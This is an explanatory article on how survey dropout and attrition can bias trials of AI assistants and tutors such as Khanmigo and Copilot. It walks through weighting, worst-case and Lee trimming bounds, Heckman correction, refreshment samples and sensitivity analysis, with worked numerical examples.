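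Assignment to the programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year (standard error 0.035), which is just compatible with no effect. In the second year, when students practised more, the effect was 0.084. Only 61% of assigned students were taking part in the sessions that year, so the estimated effect on participants is 0.084 / 0.61, or about 0.14. Oreopoulos and Low warn that this method gives an upper bound if students who left kept what they had learned, because it attributes their lasting gains to the students still taking part.

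In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, chose 0.14 as the figure to "anchor on". That figure comes from the better of the two years, and the same calculation for both years together gives 0.089. The 0.14 figure also measures participation in the whole programme, which is very different from use of the AI tutor.

Students who practised on Khan Academy often ignored its tutor, Khanmigo. Of 563 students with records from the second year, 96% had written to it at some point. But the median student did so on only one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically from late January 2026, but how often students wrote to it did not detectably change. Oreopoulos told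 Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

The trial cannot isolate the effect of using Khanmigo, because assignment also gave students about half an hour a week of structured practice. If a third of them used the tutor often, dividing the average gain of 0.084 standard deviations by one-third would suggest that frequent use adds 0.25 standard deviations, even if practice had produced the entire gain.

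Practice alone could plausibly explain the gain. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 standard deviations per hour on the platform. For Khan Academy without the AI tutor, Eames and colleagues (2026) estimated 0.0047 on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. However, the trial's estimate has a standard error of 0.0040, so it does not rule out a useful contribution from the tutor.

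Isolating the tutor's effect requires randomising access to the tutor itself. Oreopoulos and colleagues did this in a short companion experiment in the same district. Students with AI help did better on the next question, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

### Choosing between the offer and the use

The effect of the offer is a good forecast only for a firm or school district that would introduce the tool much as the trial did. The effect also depends on which other tools the control group could use. Most workers in the Copilot experiment could also use tools such as ChatGPT, so being assigned to the control group did not mean giving up AI altogether, as it did for METR's developers. A licence might save more time for people who have no other assistant.

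Developers also need to know the effect of using the tool, because a small effect of offering it could mean that it works badly or that few people use it, and these problems need different solutions.

Harm is another reason to look beyond the average effect of offering an assistant. Suppose 5% of the people who receive one come to rely on it so heavily that they make 10 more mistakes a month, while everyone else is unaffected. The average increase is half a mistake a month. A company that looked only at this figure could miss serious overreliance among a few of its staff.

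Neither estimate directly predicts what would happen if an organisation pushed people to use a tool more. The Copilot estimate describes people who became regular users once they had a licence, and those who need persuading may benefit less. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Robinson and colleagues (2026) in which human tutors got pupils to use a literacy platform more without raising their achievement. By contrast, *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports large gains from a Khan Academy experiment in India with supervised support in schools. An organisation considering such support should therefore randomise the support itself.

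## When do attrition checks and weighting work?

The Khan Academy and Copilot trials had results even for people who had stopped taking part, from a school district's tests and Microsoft's telemetry. Most studies of AI assistants rely on questionnaires, so they have no results for people who stop answering. Researchers often respond by checking whether the leavers resembled the stayers, or by giving more weight to the stayers who most resemble the leavers. Both methods can fail without any sign in the data.

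### Comparing stayers with leavers

Researchers usually check for attrition bias by comparing the average baseline measures, collected at the start of a study, of people who stayed and people who left. If the difference is not statistically significant, they often conclude that dropout was random.

Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, used this check at North Carolina's transport department, where 175 employees tried Microsoft 365 Copilot for eight weeks. All of them answered a survey beforehand, and 133 answered a second in the final week. The 42 who didn't answer the second survey had rated Copilot's expected usefulness at 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.82 among those who did. They had also expected it to be slightly easier to use and more trustworthy. None of these differences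 was statistically significant, and Shoghli and colleagues concluded that attrition was "largely random rather than systematic".

That conclusion is too strong. The 0.15-point difference in expected usefulness has a confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.37, so the leavers may have been noticeably more optimistic. The study's main finding, a 0.23-point fall in rated usefulness, is well within that range. The check also counted nine people as stayers whom the researchers later excluded for giving the same answer to all 16 questions in one of the surveys.

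Even so, the initial difference between stayers and leavers would have little effect on average expectations. The stayers' average differs from the whole group's by the share who left times that difference, which here is 0.24 × 0.15, or about 0.04 points. The check cannot show whether the two averages were still close eight weeks later.

### How large a difference can the check detect?

In a small study, even a large difference between stayers and leavers may not be statistically significant. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) asked 29 Portuguese doctors and medical students to use an AI clinical assistant for five working days. Only 16 completed the final questionnaire. Asked if they would recommend the assistant, 13 of them gave it 9 or 10 out of 10, and nobody gave it 6 or less. The recommendation score, which is the percentage of people giving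 9 or 10 minus the percentage giving 0 to 6, was 81.2.

To check for bias, the researchers compared daily ratings from 15 of the completers with those from the 13 people who had not finished. Completers rated the time saved at 4.40 out of 5 and the others at 4.12, but the difference was not significant.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the smallest detectable difference between two groups is approximately

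2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With groups of 15 and 13, this is about 1.06 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on the rating scale. The people who left would have had to give an average rating of about 3.6 for the check to detect the difference reliably. It would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four.

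Ratings also varied about twice as much among the people who left (a standard deviation of 0.99, compared with 0.50 for those who stayed), so a few of them may have been quite dissatisfied, which the averages would not show.

Corga da Silva and colleagues, all affiliated with the assistant's developer, acknowledge that the comparison had little statistical power. They also recalculated the recommendation score under different assumptions about the 13 people who did not answer. The score falls to 44.8 if all 13 would have given 7 or 8, and to zero if all would have given 6 or less. These figures are more informative about the uncertainty than the significance test is.

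### Dropout caused by later experience

Even with a larger sample, the first survey could not have shown how useful Copilot would turn out to be for the transport department's employees. They answered it before they had access to Copilot, and most had rarely or never used it.

Suppose 100 people all rate a tool's expected usefulness at 4. Half find it as useful as they expected, and the other half are disappointed and would now rate it at 2. If 45 of the satisfied people and 25 of the disappointed ones answer the final survey, the average rating is 3.3, although the average for all 100 is 3. A baseline check would show no difference between stayers and leavers. Vella and Blincoe's comparison of software engineers who stayed in their study with those who left had the same limitation.

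The daily ratings in the DR. INFO study are better suited to this purpose because participants gave them while using the assistant. But attrition affected these ratings too, with 27 people submitting one on the first day and only 12 on the fifth. The researchers found no significant change in the ratings over the week, but that test covered only the ten people who submitted ratings on all five days.

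### Equal dropout rates

In a randomised trial, researchers often compare the share of people lost from each group. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people discuss feminism aloud with an AI model that either took a side or was not instructed to. A control group recorded their own views instead. About 29% of the 870 people who passed the first attention check were missing from the final analysis. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.064), and the researchers thought attrition was unlikely to have caused systematic bias.

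A p-value of 0.064 does not show that the attrition rates were equal. The timing of the losses is more reassuring, because nearly four-fifths of the people lost never talked with the AI and so cannot have left because of its arguments. However, the groups had different tasks, and some people may have been willing to make a short recording but not to talk to an AI for ten minutes.

As with A/B tests, equal dropout rates can hide a bias if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose a trial has two groups, each with 50 novices who score 50 on a task and 50 experts who score 70, and AI has no effect on anyone's score. Twenty novices leave the AI group because they find the tool confusing, and 20 experts leave the control group because they want to use AI. Both groups lose 20% of their members, but AI appears to add five points because the remaining AI users average 62.5 and the remaining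 controls average 57.5.

Researchers can look for attrition bias by comparing baseline results in four groups: stayers and leavers with the tool, and stayers and leavers without it. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022), an econometrics methods paper, distinguishes two questions that these comparisons can help answer. The first is whether the trial gives a fair estimate for the people who responded, which requires the respondents in the two arms to be comparable. The second is whether it gives a fair estimate for everyone who entered, which the paper checks by testing whether all four groups had the same average at baseline.

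In the paper's example, respondents started with considerably more valuable livestock than the people who dropped out. The data passed the first test but failed the second, so the estimate might be sound for respondents but had to be corrected before it could describe everyone. According to the paper, the first test may also miss a real problem.

### When the outcome is measured only at the end

A baseline check is especially limited when a study did not measure its main outcome early on. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) contacted 149 people a year after they had completed a five-week experiment with AI assistants. Only 114 answered the follow-up survey, which was the researchers' first measurement of problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives.

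Those who answered were older and less impulsive than those who didn't, and a smaller share had reported a mental-health condition (47%, compared with 74%). The groups did not differ significantly in their motives for using AI or in an earlier measure of dependence on it. But with 114 people who answered and 35 who didn't, the check had 80% power to detect only differences of at least 0.54 standard deviations.

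Average problematic use among all 149 people could be higher or lower than among the 114 who remained. Suh and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative because the people who remained included fewer heavy users and fewer people with mental-health conditions. But having a mental-health condition was only weakly related to problematic use. Older people were also more likely to remain and reported more problematic use, which could have raised the estimates.

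The study provides better evidence about how people's motives relate to later problems. People who had reported any use of AI to escape their problems scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale of problematic use a year later. The analysis adjusted for age, education and mental health. If nothing else affected both staying in the study and problematic use, the people who stayed would still be representative of others with the same characteristics, and dropout would not distort the relationship. Dropout could distort it if people whose AI use had become problematic were less likely to respond.

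The data cannot show whether problematic use increased over the year, and they are weak evidence of how common it is. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of the scale, so a few severe cases among the 35 missing people could change that share considerably.

### The fourth session of the essay-writing study

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an MIT study, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools. A headset recorded their brain activity as they wrote. Of the 60 people recruited, 55 completed three sessions, and the researchers reported results for 54, with 18 in each group.

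The fourth session was optional and paid an extra $50. Nine people from the ChatGPT group came and wrote without tools, and nine from the unaided group used ChatGPT. The search-engine group had no fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues found that the former ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain areas, which they interpreted as under-engagement after earlier AI use.

Participants did not know they would switch conditions, so the switch cannot have kept anyone away. The researchers attribute the low attendance to scheduling, but people who enjoyed the earlier sessions or had more free time may also have been more willing to return. Comparing the nine people in a group who returned with the nine who didn't would do little to rule this out, because a comparison that small has 80% power only for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

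The small groups also make the results uncertain. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants for 95% power to detect a medium-sized effect. They point out that participants in the fourth session wrote about topics they had already covered, so practice may have affected the results. A group that kept the same tool while returning to an old topic would have helped separate the effect of switching tools from that of practice. The original paper also gives contradictory accounts of which of the two groups was better at quoting from its essays in that session.

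The earlier sessions provide stronger evidence, though of a narrower effect. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had difficulty quoting from their essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The six missing people could not explain a gap that large. By the third session, when participants expected the question, six ChatGPT users could not quote correctly, compared with two in each of the other groups. ChatGPT therefore seems to have reduced people's memory of their own wording. The fourth session is too small and selective to show whether using ChatGPT had lasting effects on their thinking.

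### Weighting the people who stay

If a check finds that some kinds of people left more often, researchers can try to correct for it by giving more weight to the people of those kinds who stayed. This requires the missing-at-random assumption. Let Y be the outcome, X the characteristics recorded for everyone, and R equal 1 if a person responds and 0 if not. Data are missing at random if

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X).

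In words, once we know someone's recorded characteristics, X, their outcome would not help us predict whether they respond. Dropout may still depend on anything in X. Researchers cannot test the assumption using the study's data alone, because they would need the missing outcomes.

Inverse probability weighting counts each respondent as one divided by their estimated chance of responding. Someone with a 25% chance counts as four people, representing themselves and three similar people who did not respond. Let e(X) be the chance of responding for people with characteristics X. Then

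E[R·Y / e(X)] = E[E(R | X) · E(Y | X) / e(X)] = E[E(Y | X)] = E(Y).

The first step uses the missing-at-random assumption that response and outcome are unrelated among people with the same X, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. E(R | X) is the chance of responding, so it cancels with e(X), leaving the average outcome for everyone who started.

Suppose an assistant saves each of 100 novices one hour a week and each of 100 experts three. The true average is two hours, but only 40% of the novices and 80% of the experts respond.

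| Group | Started | Responded | Hours saved | Weight | People represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 40 | 1 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | 100 |
| Experts | 100 | 80 | 3 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |

The unweighted average is (40 × 1 + 80 × 3) / 120, or 2.33 hours. The weighted average is (100 × 1 + 100 × 3) / 200, or 2 hours.

This works because the novices who responded were typical of all novices. Now suppose half of the novices save two hours and the other half save nothing. The average for novices is still one hour, and 40 of them still respond, but those who save nothing may be more or less likely to respond than the others.

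| Novices who respond | Unweighted average | Weighted average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 who save two hours, 20 who save nothing | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 30 who save two hours, 10 who save nothing | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 10 who save two hours, 30 who save nothing | 2.17 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

In the second row, unhappy novices leave more often, and weighting removes only half of the error. In the third row, unhappy novices are more likely to stay, perhaps because they want to complain, and weighting makes the error larger. The unweighted average included too few novices, but too many of those were unhappy, and these two errors partly cancelled out. The weights are the same in all three rows because the overall response rate among novices doesn't change.

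In a randomised trial, the tool may affect who responds. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* considers weighting conditions that do not allow for this and that imply equal dropout rates across arms. Researchers can relax these conditions by estimating the chance of responding separately in each arm, but the missing-at-random assumption must then hold in both.

### Using what people reported before they left

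Weighting can correct the second row of the table if researchers recorded the novices' early experience. Suppose a survey after one month had identified which novices were saving time. Of the 50 who were saving time, 30 responded at the end, so each counts as 1.67 people. Of the 50 who weren't, 10 responded, so each counts as 5. The weighted average for novices is then one hour, and the overall average is again two hours.

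The same idea extends to studies with many surveys. At each one, researchers estimate the chance that a person who has answered so far will answer again, using everything recorded up to that point. The weight at survey *t* is

1 / (p₂ × p₃ × … × pₜ),

where p₂ is the chance of answering the second survey after answering the first, p₃ is the chance of answering the third after answering the first two, and so on. Someone with a 90% chance of answering the second survey and a 50% chance of then answering the third has a 45% chance of remaining, and therefore a weight of about 2.2 in the third survey. These weights suit people who leave for good. A person who skips a survey and later returns needs a separate estimate of the chance of coming back.

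The missing-at-random assumption is more plausible in a study with repeated surveys than in one with only baseline data, because the repeated surveys can record people's early disappointments. The assumption still fails if someone is happy at one survey, becomes frustrated the following week and leaves before the next survey. More frequent surveys would catch some of these cases, although they might also cause more people to drop out. Telemetry can help by recording errors and falling use without requiring another survey.

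### Extreme weights and empty groups

Weighting becomes unreliable when some groups have very few respondents. If only two of the 100 novices respond, each has a weight of 50, and half of the estimate depends on two people. The effective sample size, a common measure of the information left, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the original example, the 120 respondents are worth about 107 equally weighted people. With two novices and 80 experts, the 82 respondents are worth only about eight.

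Suh and colleagues' follow-up would face this problem if it were weighted by age. Only three of the 114 people who remained were aged 18 to 25. If the original 149 had included 12 people of that age, each of the three would count as four people, and one unusual answer could noticeably change the results.

Researchers often cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias. In the example with two novices, if the weights are capped at ten, the novices represent 20 people instead of 100, and the estimated average saving rises from 2 hours to 2.67. Reporting results with several caps would show readers how much the estimate depends on the cap.

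Weighting cannot correct for a group in which nobody responds, because each weight is one divided by the chance of responding, and that chance is zero. For example, no weighting of the people who attended the fourth essay-writing session can make them represent the search-engine group, since nobody from that group attended. Statistical software may not reveal such gaps. A model that predicts response from age may estimate a small chance of responding for an age group in which nobody did, then produce weights for everyone else without a warning.

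Researchers can find the gap with a simple check: add up the weights, which should roughly equal the number of people who started. If no novices respond, the 80 experts' weights add up to 100 instead of 200. Researchers should also check that the weighted respondents match the original group on each baseline measure. When a group is missing entirely, they can report results for the remaining groups or state what they are assuming about the missing one. Here, the data support an estimate of three hours for experts but no estimate for novices.

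## What can be concluded when dropout depends on the outcome?

Weighting cannot remove the bias when people leave for unrecorded reasons related to the outcome. Researchers can then either report the range of answers the data allow or collect new data about the people who left.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious method assumes nothing about the missing people. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski set out a general version for experiments in 2000. Researchers calculate the result once with the lowest possible outcome for every missing person and once with the highest. If a share r of people respond, with an average outcome of m, and no outcome can be below L or above H, the average for everyone lies between

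r × m + (1 − r) × L and r × m + (1 − r) × H.

In the second round of Vella and Blincoe's survey of software engineers, 84% of 101 people reported better productivity. Six of the 101 had not been eligible for the first round. If the 84% also holds for the 95 who took part in both rounds, 80 of them reported an improvement. The other 63 of the original 158 are missing from the second round. The share for all 158 would then lie between 50.6% (80 / 158), if none of the 63 would have reported an improvement, and 90.5% (143 / 158), if all of them would have.

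The six newcomers widen the range slightly. In a sample of 101, 84% is 85 people, and up to six of them could be newcomers, so between 79 and 85 of the other 95 must have reported an improvement. If we don't assume that the newcomers resembled the others, the share for all 158 lies between 50% and 94%.

The true share could therefore have been far lower than the first round's 84%, or somewhat higher, so the identical percentages in the two rounds are weak evidence that opinions were stable. Vella and Blincoe suspect that disillusioned engineers were less motivated to answer a second questionnaire about AI.

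For a yes-or-no question, the distance between the bounds equals the share of people missing, which is 40 percentage points here. A larger survey with the same dropout rate would have bounds just as far apart. For an outcome with no natural limits, such as hours saved, researchers have to choose a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the bounds depend on that choice.

### Lee's trimming bounds

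Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method that often gives a much narrower range than worst-case bounds. Lee studied whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages, using a randomised trial that compared applicants who could enrol with others who could not. But only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job. Worst-case bounds put the effect on wages four years after random assignment between −75% and +80%.

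Survey dropout creates the same problem in a trial of an AI assistant. Suppose 1,000 office workers get an assistant and another 1,000 do not. After six months, researchers ask how many hours a week each person saves compared with before the trial. In the AI group, 900 people answer: 150 save nothing, 600 save 2 hours and 150 save 6 hours, for an average of 2.33 hours. In the control group, 750 answer and save an average of 1 hour. The simple difference is 1.33 hours, but the AI group's respondents include people who would have stopped responding in the control group.

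Lee's method deals with these extra people in four steps:

1. Find the extra share of people who answered. The AI group kept 90% and the control group 75%, so 15% of people answer only if they have AI.
2. Express this as a share of those who answered in the AI group: (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.90 = 1/6, or 150 of the 900.
3. Assume that these 150 were the people who saved least, and remove them. The other 750 save an average of 2.8 hours, so the effect is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8 hours.
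4. Assume instead that they were the people who saved most, and remove those. The average falls to 1.6 hours, so the effect is 0.6 hours.

The true effect is therefore between 0.6 and 1.8 hours, leaving aside chance error. If more people had stayed in the control group, researchers would trim that group instead.

These bounds describe only the people who would answer whether or not they had the assistant, whom *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) calls "always-responders". In the example, they make up 75% of each group, although nobody can tell which members of the AI group they are. A company deciding whether to buy licences also needs to know about the other 25%. If nobody could save less than 0 or more than 6 hours, worst-case bounds for all 2,000 people run from −0.15 to 1.95 hours, so the average effect could be slightly negative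 even though the assistant helped the always-responders.

The amount of trimming depends on the difference between the two groups' response rates, not on how many people are missing. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps trial, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but employment was nearly equal in the two groups, so Lee's bounds on the wage effect were narrow, at 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had recorded wages, and the bounds widened to −1.9% and 9.3%.

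### When AI keeps some people in and drives others out

The method assumes that assignment to the assistant moves response in only one direction. In the example, having AI may persuade people to stay, but it must not cause anyone to leave who would have stayed without it. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that this must hold for every participant, not just on average.

That is a strong assumption in studies of AI assistants, because keen users may leave the control group while frustrated novices leave the AI group. Researchers cannot detect this from response rates, since different mixtures of people can produce the same totals.

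| Type of person | Number per 1,000 if AI only keeps people in | Number per 1,000 if AI also drives people out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with or without AI | 750 | 650 |
| Answers only with AI | 150 | 250 |
| Answers only without AI | 0 | 100 |
| Never answers | 100 | 0 |
| **Answers in the AI group** | **900** | **900** |
| **Answers in the control group** | **750** | **750** |

Suppose the last column is the true one. The 250 people who respond only if they have AI include all 150 who save 6 hours and 100 who save 2 hours. The 650 always-responders then save an average of 1.54 hours with AI. Suppose also that the 100 people whom AI causes to drop out save no time without it. For the control group to average 1 hour, the always-responders must then save an average of 1.15 hours without AI. The true effect on them is about 0.4 hours, below the supposed minimum of 0.6.

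Lee's bounds can mislead even when the assumption is only slightly violated. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example of this in which the treatment has no effect on always-responders, but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46 and so wrongly exclude zero.

Researchers can drop the assumption that dropout goes one way if enough people respond. Lee describes a method by the statisticians Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin, which works when the response rates of the two groups add up to more than 100%. In the example they add up to 165%, so at least 65% of people must be always-responders. Researchers then trim both groups to that size. If a third of the control group's respondents save nothing, a third save 1 hour and a third save 2 hours, the bounds widen to 0.4 and 2.1 hours, so the assistant still helps the always-responders.

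Baseline data can also help. In the previous section's example, losing 20 novices from the AI group and 20 experts from the control group produced a false five-point gain. Lee's method would not correct it, because the method trims nobody when losses are equal. Trimming novices and experts separately gives the correct answer of zero, because everyone within each type had the same score. This works only if researchers recorded who was a novice at the start and if, within each type, assignment to the AI group either only increases dropout or only reduces it.

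Lee shows that calculating bounds within groups of similar people and then averaging those bounds never makes the result wider, and often makes it narrower. For example, if everyone with the same job saves the same amount of time, trimming a few of them cannot change the average for that job.

### Trials of AI that use trimming

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, is an early example of AI research that used Lee's method. In early 2023 they gave 453 professionals two writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) for the second. The ChatGPT group finished that task 11 minutes faster, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations, and received grades 0.45 standard deviations higher. Attrition was 11% in the ChatGPT group and 6% in the control group. Noy and Zhang report that Lee bounds confirmed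 both results.

The control group kept 94% of its members and the ChatGPT group 89%, so the method removes about 5% of the remaining controls. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, this moves the control average by only about 0.11 standard deviations in either direction, far less than either effect. The experiment is now largely out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it shows that a moderate difference in dropout does not necessarily cast doubt on a large effect.

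The result of the follow-up survey two months later is less certain. Among respondents, 42% of the former ChatGPT group and 27% of the control group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week. The overall response rate was 83% and was balanced between the groups. If group assignment affected dropout in only one direction, equal response rates mean no respondents need to be trimmed, and the difference of 15 percentage points stands. Without that assumption, the worst-case bounds on the difference run from about −5 to +29 points.

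A workplace experiment illustrates a convincing and an unconvincing use of trimming. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom could use Microsoft Copilot. The first task was for pairs of employees to write an action plan. The control pairs worked however they liked, while the others had to discuss the plan in a video meeting and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Each group had 97 pairs, and 93 pairs in the control group produced a document, compared with 71 in the other group.

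Documents written under the procedure scored an average of 4.96 points lower than control documents on a 22-point scale. To allow for missing documents, Farach and colleagues recalculated the difference without the best 23.7% of control documents, and then without the worst 23.7% instead. This gave bounds of −3.34 and −7.01 points, respectively, and the confidence intervals around both excluded zero.

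The one-direction assumption is plausible here, since the procedure added an obstacle to finishing, and many pairs could not arrange to meet. Violations would also matter little, because only four control pairs failed to produce a document, so at most about four of the 71 documents written under the procedure could have come from pairs who would have produced nothing without it. However, all the control pairs worked in the morning and the pairs using the procedure worked in the afternoon, and trimming cannot correct for that difference.

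In the second task, people wrote alone after one of two kinds of training. The treatment group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", and the control group learned the tool's standard features. Of the 194 people in each group, 87 in the treatment group and 123 in the control group produced a document. Perfect scores were 15 percentage points more common in the treatment group, but the bounds ran from −10 to +31 points. Farach and colleagues acknowledge that the one-direction assumption is less clear for this task. The assumption also matters more here. Because 71 people in the control group produced no document, up to 71 of the 87 treatment documents could have come from people who would not have written one with the standard training.

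The bounds describe quality only among pairs who would have finished with or without the procedure. A manager who cares about finished work should also consider that 27% of pairs following the procedure produced nothing, compared with 4% of the controls.

Bounds are subject to chance error, like any estimate. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the group that had a debunking conversation with an AI, compared with three from the group that discussed an irrelevant topic with it and none from the group that read a list of information. Because nobody dropped out of the information group, there is no sign of people who would answer only after the debunking conversation, which makes the one-direction assumption easy to accept. The bounds excluded zero for every effect that had been significant in the main analysis.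 But the confidence intervals around the bounds included zero in comparisons with the information list, so selective dropout combined with chance could explain those differences.

### Heckman's selection model

Bounds leave a range of possible effects. The economist James Heckman (1979) proposed a model that gives a single estimate, at the cost of stronger assumptions. It describes the outcome and the decision to respond with two equations:

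Y = βD + πX + U

A person responds if γD + δX + θZ + V ≥ 0.

D is 1 for people assigned to the assistant and 0 for everyone else, and β is the effect of that assignment. X stands for recorded characteristics. Z affects whether people respond but has no direct effect on the outcome. U and V stand for everything else that affects the outcome and the response, respectively.

If U and V are unrelated, dropout causes no bias once the analysis adjusts for D and X. If they are related, the respondents have unusual values of U. For example, people who enjoy working with AI may both save more time and be more willing to answer a survey about it. Heckman's model assumes that U and V follow bell curves. The average of U among respondents is then k × λ, where k depends on how closely U and V are related, and

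λ = φ(c) / Φ(c).

Here c = γD + δX + θZ, Φ(c) is the chance that someone with these characteristics responds, and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. The value of λ is large when few people respond and approaches zero when nearly everyone does. Researchers first estimate each person's chance of responding, then add λ to the equation for the outcome to account for the selection.

A suitable Z is hard to find. Lee did not use the model for Job Corps because every recorded characteristic that predicted employment could also have affected wages. In studies of AI, age, occupation and experience of AI may likewise affect both how much people benefit and whether they answer. Without a suitable Z, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curves.

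Researchers can create a Z by randomising reminders or payments for the final survey. Suppose everyone in a group has the same assistant, and the researchers offer a random half a small payment for answering and the rest a large one. With the small payment, 50% respond and report saving an average of 2.4 hours a week. With the large payment, 80% respond and report 2.1 hours. Because the researchers assigned the payments at random, the difference suggests that reluctant respondents save less time. The extra 30% who respond to the large payment must save an average of (0.8 × 2.1 − 0.5 × 2.4) / 0.3, or 1.6 hours.

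The average for everyone also depends on the 20% who would refuse even the large payment. In Heckman's model, λ is 0.80 at a response rate of 50% and 0.35 at 80%. The two reported averages then imply that k is about 0.67 and that the average for everyone is about 1.87 hours. For that to be true, the people who never answer would have to save about 0.9 hours on average. If they instead resembled the extra 30%, the overall average would be 2.0 hours. The data cannot show which figure is right, because these people never answered. With a payment large enough to bring in nearly everyone, the estimate would depend less on the model.

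In a trial, researchers should randomise the payments within both the AI group and the control group, since people may leave each for different reasons. They also have to make sure the payment or reminder does not change the outcome. A message asking how someone is getting on with their assistant might prompt them to start using it again, so a neutral reminder sent just before the final survey is safer.

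### Refreshment samples

Researchers can also learn about people who left a study by surveying a refreshment sample, a new group of people who started using the assistant at the same time. Suppose a company has a list of everyone who began using its assistant in January. Researchers survey 1,000 of them in January and again in July, when 600 respond and 50% say they usually check the assistant's answers. In July, the researchers also draw 500 people from the rest of the January list. If all 500 respond and 42% say they check, 42% is an unbiased estimate for everyone who started in January, including those who have stopped using the assistant or now use it carelessly.

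The two figures together also tell us about the 400 people who left the study. If x is the share of them who check,

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × x = 42%,

so x is 30%. The people who left were much less likely to check than those who stayed. With these sample sizes, the confidence interval for x runs from about 18% to 42%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The new sample must come from everyone who started in January, not just those still active in July, because a sample of active users would leave out the same kind of people as before. Some of the new people will also refuse to answer, perhaps for the same reasons that others left the original study, although a single survey usually loses fewer people than a follow-up survey.

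The comparison could also mislead because answering questions about checking in January may have led people to check more. The 50% would then overstate ordinary checking, and the calculation would wrongly attribute part of the gap to dropout. A refreshment sample also has no January answers, so it can show how common checking was in July but not which individuals had changed.

### Following up some of the people who left

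Researchers can also telephone a random sample of the people who dropped out if contacting everyone would be too expensive. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people answer the final survey and save an average of 2 hours a week. The researchers choose 100 of the other 400 at random and persuade all 100 to answer a few questions. If these 100 save an average of half an hour a week, the estimated average for all 1,000 is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 1.4 hours a week.

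Each of the 100 counts as four people, as in inverse probability weighting. Here, though, the researchers know the chance of selection because they set it, so they do not have to assume that the people who left resemble those who stayed.

Lee notes that more intensive data collection can solve the problem of people who don't respond to surveys. It could not have supplied the missing wages in the Job Corps trial, because people without jobs had no wages to report. A study of AI has both kinds of missing data. Someone who ignored a survey may still be able to say whether they use an assistant, but nobody can report how long an abandoned task would have taken to finish.

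A follow-up rarely reaches everyone it selects, but it can still narrow worst-case bounds considerably. If Vella and Blincoe had chosen 30 of their 63 missing engineers at random and reached 24 of them, only a fifth of the missing group would have remained unrepresented. The gap between the bounds would have fallen from 40 percentage points to 8, not counting the chance error from relying on 24 people.

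The people chosen must be a random sample of everyone who left. Calling only those with a working telephone number, or stopping once 24 people have agreed to talk, would favour the people who are easiest to reach. Asking very few questions also helps, because someone who will not spend half an hour on a questionnaire may still say whether they use the assistant and, if not, why they stopped.

### How different would the leavers have to be?

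Without new data, researchers can still calculate how different the people who dropped out would have to be from those who stayed to overturn a conclusion. This is a sensitivity analysis, and the difference at which the conclusion changes is called the tipping point.

In the trial with 1,000 people in each group, let a be the average hours saved by the 100 people missing from the AI group, and c the average saved by the 250 missing from the control group. The effect for everyone is

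(900 × 2.33 + 100a) / 1,000 − (750 × 1 + 250c) / 1,000 = 1.35 + 0.1a − 0.25c.

Even if a is zero, the effect disappears only when c reaches 5.4 hours. The control group's respondents saved an average of 1 hour, so its missing members would need to have saved more than five times as much. The worst-case bounds included zero, but the effect would be zero only under an extreme and rather implausible pattern of dropout.

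How well the data support a conclusion also depends on how much it claims. If 80 of Vella and Blincoe's 95 returning engineers reported an improvement, they are a bare majority of the original 158, whatever the other 63 thought. The claim that at least three-quarters of the 158 would have reported an improvement is less certain, because it requires at least 39 of the 63 missing engineers to agree.

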